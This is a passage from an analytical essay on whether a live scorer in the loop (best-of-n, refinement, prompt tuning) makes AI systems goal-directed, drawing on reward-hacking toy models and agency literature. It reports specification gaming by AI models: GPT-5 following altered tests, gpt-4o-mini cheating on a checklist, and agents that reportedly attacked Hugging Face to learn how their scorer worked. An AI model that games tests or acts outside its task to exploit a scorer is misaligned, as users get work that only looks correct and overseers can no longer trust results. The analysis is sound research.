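Three methods then optimize against each scorer. Best-of-n works as usual. The stand-in for prompt tuning has a single parameter, t, between −2 and 2. It multiplies the probabilities of the five outputs by e^(−t), 1, e^t, e^(1.5t) and e^(2t), then rescales them to sum to 1. Positive t favors the rare outputs, and negative t favors output a. The optimizer chooses the t with the highest proxy reward. The stand-in for training multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ × score), with λ up to 20. The table gives the average true reward. Some values are Wahi's, and the rest are calculated directly from his setup.

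| Method | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.68 | below 0.01 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.29 | below 0.01 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.10 | below 0.01 |
| Prompt-like dial, limit of 2 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Training-like method, λ = 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Under scorer A, true reward from best-of-n rises and then falls, the pattern that Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking, with a threshold of eight draws. A few draws are usually enough to find output c, the best one. With more draws, outputs d and e also appear, and they score higher than c under scorer A. From 87 draws onward, best-of-n does worse than a single draw, and true reward eventually settles at 0.10, the value of output e.

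The prompt-like dial avoids this collapse because its limit stops it from putting most of the probability on d and e. This protection depends on Wahi's choice of limit. With a limit of 4 instead of 2, the optimizer would turn the dial all the way up and true reward would fall to 0.40. Nobody knows how to convert a real prompt's length into a setting of this dial, and Wahi presents the family as an illustration and doesn't claim that real prompts work this way.

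Under scorer B, the limit doesn't help, because the overrated output is already the most common one. The optimizer sets the dial to −2, which raises output a's probability from 50% to 92% and lowers true reward to 0.04. Best-of-n does even worse, and is harmful even with two draws.

In this example, how far the outputs move is a poor predictor of the damage. The dial moves them 1.22 nats under scorer A and nearly doubles their true reward, but it moves them only 0.44 nats under scorer B and removes almost all of their true reward. A small limit on distance protects a system only from scorer errors that are rare under the original generator.

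### Selection on top of a tuned prompt

The two methods can also amplify each other when a developer tunes a prompt and then runs best-of-n with it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original prompt produces an exploit in 0.1% of outputs and the tuned prompt does so in 5%, perhaps because it copies a phrase the scorer rewards. If the exploit always gets the top score, best-of-16 returns it on 1.6% of runs with the original prompt and 56% with the tuned one.

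In this system, the KL divergence of best-of-16 from its generator is still at most 1.84 nats, but the generator now includes the tuned prompt. Wahi points out that this bound does not limit the distance from the original system, and that developers can't get such a limit by adding the two distances because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. He recommends testing the combined system even if each part has already passed its own tests.

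## Is a system with a scorer in the loop more goal-directed?

KL divergence measures how far a scorer shifts a system's outputs, but even a large shift doesn't show that the system is pursuing a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way, and proposes this adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence.

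### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If an experimenter reverses the odds, so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, going right gets it with probability 0.30 and going left with 0.70. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent under the definition. The mouse needs a chance to learn, because if the experimenter moves the cheese for a single trial without warning, even a mouse intent on the cheese will go right.

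Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what one includes in the system. Suppose the heater it controls starts to cool the room instead. The installed thermostat keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to a new environment, while the finished policy generally doesn't, because it stops changing when training ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

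### Changing the scorer after release

Changing the scorer can change the effects of a system's actions, because the scorer determines how outputs turn into scores. Suppose the tests for `generate_integers` are in a file that the generator can't see. The user's description still asks for even digits, but someone edits the file so that the expected output for the inputs 10 and 14 is 10, 12 and 14. Programs that collect all even numbers now pass, and programs that collect even digits fail one test out of three.

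The system with a frozen prompt never runs the tests, so editing them doesn't change the probability of any program it could write. The KL divergence between its output distributions before and after the edit is zero.

Best-of-16 changes its choice on the next run, as long as the generator writes some programs of the newly favored kind. If half of its programs collect all even numbers, practically every run now returns one. Suppose instead that the developer had tuned the prompt on the old tests, so it now contains the rule that "digits" means 0 to 9, and only 1% of programs collect all even numbers. At least one such program then turns up in 15% of runs. In the other 85%, the best candidates are digit programs that pass two of the three tests, and the system returns one of them, as it did before the edit.

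A refinement loop can go further, because the failure message contains the expected output for 10 and 14, which is 10, 12 and 14. The generator can rewrite the program to match, even if it would almost never have written that program on a first attempt. It could instead follow the user's description and report that the test looks wrong.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini came close to running this experiment on real models with their impossible coding tasks, in which they altered a test and left the instructions alone. GPT-5 usually followed the altered test on the SWE-bench tasks, and hiding the tests nearly eliminated such passes, so access to the scorer made a very large difference. But the cheating rates also varied greatly with the kind of task and the wording of the prompt. A scorer in the loop lets a system follow a changed target, but how often it does depends on the task, the generator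 and the prompt. These models could also edit the test files, which is more access than a refinement loop needs.

The experiment works only if the request stays the same. In the second build of the program-writing system, the tests are examples in the user's description, so editing one changes the request. A generator with a frozen prompt would read the new example and might write a program to match it without running any tests.

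Kenton and colleagues also give a way to tell whether a system pursues something for its own sake. The experimenter cuts the link between a variable and its effects, then checks whether the system still adapts to changes in that variable. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. If passing the tests no longer had anything to do with being useful to the user, best-of-n would still return whatever passes the tests. By this criterion, it pursues the proxy reward for its own sake, and true reward rises only as long as the two agree.

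### How well a goal predicts behavior

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compute a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, has three steps for a single decision:

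1. Write the goal as a utility function U and predict how systems of varying competence would pursue it. The predicted probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × U), the same rule as in soft best-of-n. At β = 0 the choice is random, and a very large β means near-perfect pursuit.
2. Find the β whose predictions fit the system's actual behavior best. The measure of fit is the average logarithm of the probability that the predictions gave to what the system did.
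3. Subtract the same average for a uniformly random guess.

With two options, a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the maximum, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how well the goal predicts behavior, not on whether the system achieves the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign to the score of systems that do worse than chance would fix this.

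We can apply the measure to the program-writing system, where the goal is to pass the tests, again with invented numbers. The generator writes either digit programs or number programs. Under the plain prompt it writes each half the time, and under a prompt tuned on the original tests it writes digit programs 99% of the time. In the refinement loop, each revision after a failed test has a 30% chance of switching to the kind that passes.

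| System | Tests always require digits | Tests require digits or numbers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one output | 0 | 0 |
| Plain prompt, best-of-4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Plain prompt, best-of-16 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tuned prompt, one output | 0.64 | 0 |
| Tuned prompt, best-of-16 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Tuned prompt, up to four revisions | 0.68 | 0.33 |

A frozen prompt looks almost as goal-directed as best-of-16 with the plain prompt unless the tests vary. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behavior only under the observed conditions, so a goal that fits there may not fit elsewhere. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish real goals from accidental matches, but leave this to future work.

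The table also shows that a system with a scorer in the loop isn't necessarily strongly directed toward the score. Best-of-16 on top of the tuned prompt scores 0.01 when the tests vary, because its samples include almost no number programs to choose from.

The result also depends on the choice of goal. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore expect little insight from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. The goal has to involve something the text affects, such as a test result.

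Reaching an easy target is also weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best route through a small grid with a cliff along one edge, then made the goal region larger. Directedness toward the official goal fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the route always led to the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal very well. Weak test suites probably have the same effect, because if almost any program passes, passing is little evidence that the system was aiming to pass.

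*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious problem for any general ranking of systems by goal-directedness. It matters less for the scorer-change test, which needs only the outputs before and after the edit, not a theory of goals. The test still depends on a person's choice of which parts count as the system.

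### Recovery, selection and control

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. Flint treats the engine and the thing it works on as one system.

Flint's definition describes a different property from the scorer-change test, because a disturbance, unlike a change of scorer, leaves the target in place. Suppose someone inserts a bug into a program while the system is working on it. With a frozen prompt and one output, the bug reaches the user. Best-of-16 usually returns one of the other fifteen candidates, but it can't catch a bug inserted after selection. A refinement loop that tests the program again before returning it can find and repair the bug.

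GEPA also has some of this robustness during offline tuning. If a candidate prompt loses a useful rule, the failures that the rule prevented come back, and a later rewrite may restore the rule. After release, no part of the deployed system would restore a deleted rule.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski separates two kinds of optimization that Flint's definition treats alike. A selection process can examine many options and keep the best one. A control process, such as a thermostat, has to act on its current situation and can't try alternatives and go back. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, compares a heat-seeking missile, which steers toward its target, with a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back until they find the target.

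Best-of-n is selection in this sense, and so is offline tuning, which selects among prompts. Refinement loops may or may not be, depending on whether the agent can discard a bad attempt. Reflexion's household agent could, because its simulator was reset before each attempt. An agent that controls a real home has to continue from whatever it has already done.

Best-of-n only filters finished outputs and doesn't plan, but it can still count as optimization because not every definition requires planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Best-of-n fits this definition almost word for word if the scorer counts as part of the system, but a guided missile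 probably doesn't fit it. Demski thinks a missile's planning probably relies on formulas instead of search, although he isn't sure about real missiles. He prefers to call both kinds of process optimization.

Still, the objection is right that best-of-n maximizes the score of one output at a time, so it never accepts a lower score on one request to get a higher score on a later one. A chess program also compares many moves before it makes one, but it judges each move by its effect on the rest of the game. If the outputs are plans, best-of-n can return a good plan, but only one that the generator has already written. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* draws a related distinction between search by acting in the world and search inside a model of it. The essay questions the intuition that search inside a model is more powerful and more agent-like, since both kinds of search steer part of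 the world into a smaller set of states.

### When the tuner belongs to the system

If a thermostat's designers can count as part of the system, so can the developer who tunes a prompt. When she reruns the search after a change in the metric, the system follows the scorer with a delay. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests a day and she re-tunes it every Sunday. If the metric changes at a random time, the next re-tuning is three and a half days away on average, and about 3,500 requests get outputs suited to the old scorer in the meantime. Daily re-tuning cuts that to about 500. If she tuned before every request, using that request's own tests, she would be doing inference-time optimization, much like GEPA's search on the kernels it had to write.

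Re-tuning therefore closes much of the gap, but only for changes that many requests share. If every request comes with its own tests, last week's tests are a poor guide to what today's user wants. Best-of-n uses each request's own tests to choose among the candidate outputs for that request.

Including the developer in the system also changes what it pursues. She uses the score as a means to quality, so she would replace the metric if she learned that it no longer tracked quality. GEPA running without supervision would keep raising the score. This difference depends on her noticing the problem, which a rising pass rate can make harder, as in Wahi's contract system.

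Re-tuning can create influences that the developer didn't intend. Recommendation systems, for example, can learn to push users toward extreme views because such users are easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal meant to remove the incentive to change people's opinions, in which the system maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if the developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people changes the model, and therefore the recommendations. Similarly, a prompt's effects on its users can influence later versions of the prompt if developers re-tune it every week on those users' ratings, but not if they tune it once on a fixed dataset.

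Wahi distinguishes optimization against a fixed scorer from *co-adaptation*, in which developers repair a scorer after the system has exploited it and later optimization responds to the repair. When developers fix a bad test, best-of-n uses the corrected version on its next run, while a frozen prompt keeps any exploit it picked up until somebody tunes it again. A mistaken edit to the tests also affects best-of-n on its next run, but not the frozen prompt.

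### Choosing a prompt for each request

A system can also tune offline and still choose a prompt for each request. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) starts from the observation that no single prompt is best for every question. If one prompt solves only the first of two questions and another solves only the second, using either prompt for both questions scores 50%, while choosing the right prompt for each scores 100%.

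A live question has no answer key with which to compare prompts. Prompt-OIRL uses records of how existing prompts performed on arithmetic questions with known answers to train a small model that predicts whether a given prompt will lead to a correct answer on a given question. When a new question arrives, a language model proposes candidate prompts, and the system uses the one with the highest predicted chance of a correct answer. The small model makes this prediction from the question and the prompt alone, so the system needs to generate only one answer, using the chosen prompt.

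This is best-of-n applied to prompts. Replacing the small model can change the system's behavior on the next request, so the design passes the scorer-change test with respect to that model. If the developers change how they grade answers, the system's choices stay the same until they retrain the small model. The small model's influence is also coarse, because two different answers written under the same prompt get the same score.

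### Memory that outlasts a run

The agent in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) works out the rules of a software system by changing records and watching what else changes. If editing the quantity on an order line also changes the total, there is probably a rule connecting the two. The agent writes each rule as a condition and an effect, and adds, refines or retires rules as the software changes. All of the adaptation happens in this list of rules, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

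The agent does this only during a discovery stage. In the application stage, it answers questions from the finished list and can't experiment. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, it therefore adapts only during discovery. The agent aims to predict accurately, not to get a high score from a scorer, so it shows how a system can adapt through text but not that the system pursues a score.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used both offline tuning and inference-time feedback in their smart-home study. They tuned prompts with MIPROv2 on 441 examples. Separately, they built a Reflexion agent in which a language model checks the record after every action for confused reasoning and repeated errors. When a check fails, the agent writes a reflection and adds it to a memory that holds up to three.

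The original Reflexion agent reflects between attempts at a task, while the smart-home agent reflects during a single attempt, so the evaluator can influence its very next action. The memory is empty at the start of each task, so reflections don't carry over to the next request. The reward starts at 1, and after each action the agent multiplies it by the evaluator's new verdict, which is either 0 or 1. After one 0, the product stays at 0, so the agent writes a reflection after every later action. From then on, replacing the evaluator would not change the agent's behavior, even though the agent still consults it.

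The scorer's influence can build up when several runs share a memory. Wahi notes that a single best-of-n call can exploit a scorer without any lasting change, but that a revised judge prompt or an exploit stored in shared memory can carry information into later calls. He concludes that a system can adapt even if its weights never change. The table compares the designs.

| Design | When a changed scorer first affects an output | What it can change |
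|---|---|---|
| Frozen prompt | Not until someone tunes again | Nothing in the meantime |
| Regular re-tuning | After the next tuning run | The prompt for all later requests |
| Prompt choice for each request | On the next request | Which candidate prompt the system uses |
| Best-of-n | On the next request | Which of n outputs the system returns |
| Refinement loop | In the next round of scoring | What the generator writes |
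| Refinement loop with shared memory | In the next round of scoring | What the generator writes, now and on later requests |

### Goals that a prompt can state

A frozen prompt can give the generator a goal without giving it a scorer. For example, an optimizer might return a prompt instructing the model to consider several programs, work through the user's examples for each, and keep the one that handles the most cases. A capable model can do this in its own reasoning. The system then searches on every run, even though nothing outside the model computes a score.

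Hubinger and colleagues analyze this case in general terms. They call the process that produces a system, such as training, the *base optimizer*. If the resulting system is itself an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective can differ from the one the base optimizer used to select it. They argue that learned search is especially useful in varied environments, because one search procedure can handle many cases that would otherwise need separate rules. A general assistant receives varied requests, which gives some reason to expect tuning to favor prompts that tell a strong model to search.

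In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, GEPA with its metric would be the base optimizer, and a model that follows the search instruction would come close to a mesa-optimizer. Anyone can read the goal in the prompt, however, whereas their main concern is objectives hidden in trained weights. Even so, the model may interpret the instruction in a way that its author didn't expect.

The offline-tuned system fails the scorer-change test. Editing the developer's hidden metric after release has no effect, because the model works toward the goal in the prompt. But if a user adds an example that changes what counts as correct, the model can adapt. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it may then be an agent with respect to the user's request but not the metric. MacDermott and colleagues similarly argue that when agents receive their goal as an instruction, a measurement that leaves out the instruction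 will understate how goal-directed they are.

The objection therefore refutes the broad claim that a system without a live scorer is not very goal-directed, but not the narrower claim that a live scorer makes the system follow that particular scorer.

### What the generator learned in training

Both builds use a generator that developers have already optimized against scorers, often including reward models and tests. On familiar requests, a scorer at inference time can therefore add little to what training has already done. If 99% of a generator's outputs pass the tests, selecting a passing one moves the output distribution by at most −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats. If only 10% pass, the limit is 2.3 nats. The scorer therefore has the most influence where training left the generator weak, and on requests whose tests differ from those used in training.

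Both builds use the same generator, so past training alone can't explain why one follows a changed scorer and the other doesn't, though it can make the difference larger. In the 2026 experiments on specification gaming, reinforcement learning raised the cheating rates of open models, which suggests that some generators have a stronger tendency to pursue whatever earns a reward. A refinement loop gives such a generator more to act on than a frozen prompt does, because it supplies a score and an error message as well as the request and the prompt.

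Training also complicates Kenton and colleagues' view that a finished policy no longer adapts. A language model's weights stay fixed after release, but its behavior still changes with what it reads. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' checklist experiment, gpt-4o-mini sometimes cheated when given feedback, but never without it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the reward and reflections in the prompt.

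### Bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people should expect advanced AI to take the form of many services rather than one agent with its own goals. A service performs a bounded task with limited resources in limited time. Developers do much of the optimization while building the service, using increasingly automated tools. A strong search can therefore produce a system that doesn't itself search for ways to increase its score. Drexler makes the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where training uses reward to adjust an agent, but the trained agent doesn't necessarily seek that reward.

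The frozen prompt closely matches this description, because GEPA searches during development and the deployed system answers each request and stops. Regular re-tuning matches it too, because the adaptation is part of the development process, which Drexler also expects services to automate.

A scorer in the loop moves part of the optimization from development into the service, but the resulting system can still be bounded. Best-of-16 generates sixteen outputs for a request, returns one and keeps nothing afterward. The developer controls the strength of the optimization by limiting the number of outputs, the number of rounds or the time. These limits can be generous, and h1 worked on some proofs for days.

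A live scorer also makes it harder for the developer to check behavior in advance. If she tests a frozen prompt on held-out tasks, she can expect similar outputs on similar requests as long as the generator stays the same. With a live scorer, her test results also depend on the scorer she used, and a later change to it can alter the outputs even if the prompt and generator stay the same.

A service stops being bounded in Drexler's sense if it can extend its own budget, carry goals from one request to the next, or act outside its task to affect the score. Adding a scorer to best-of-n does not by itself give a system any of these abilities. A system is more likely to develop them as it gains tools, lasting memory and more access to the scorer. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted outside their task, apparently to learn how their scorer worked.
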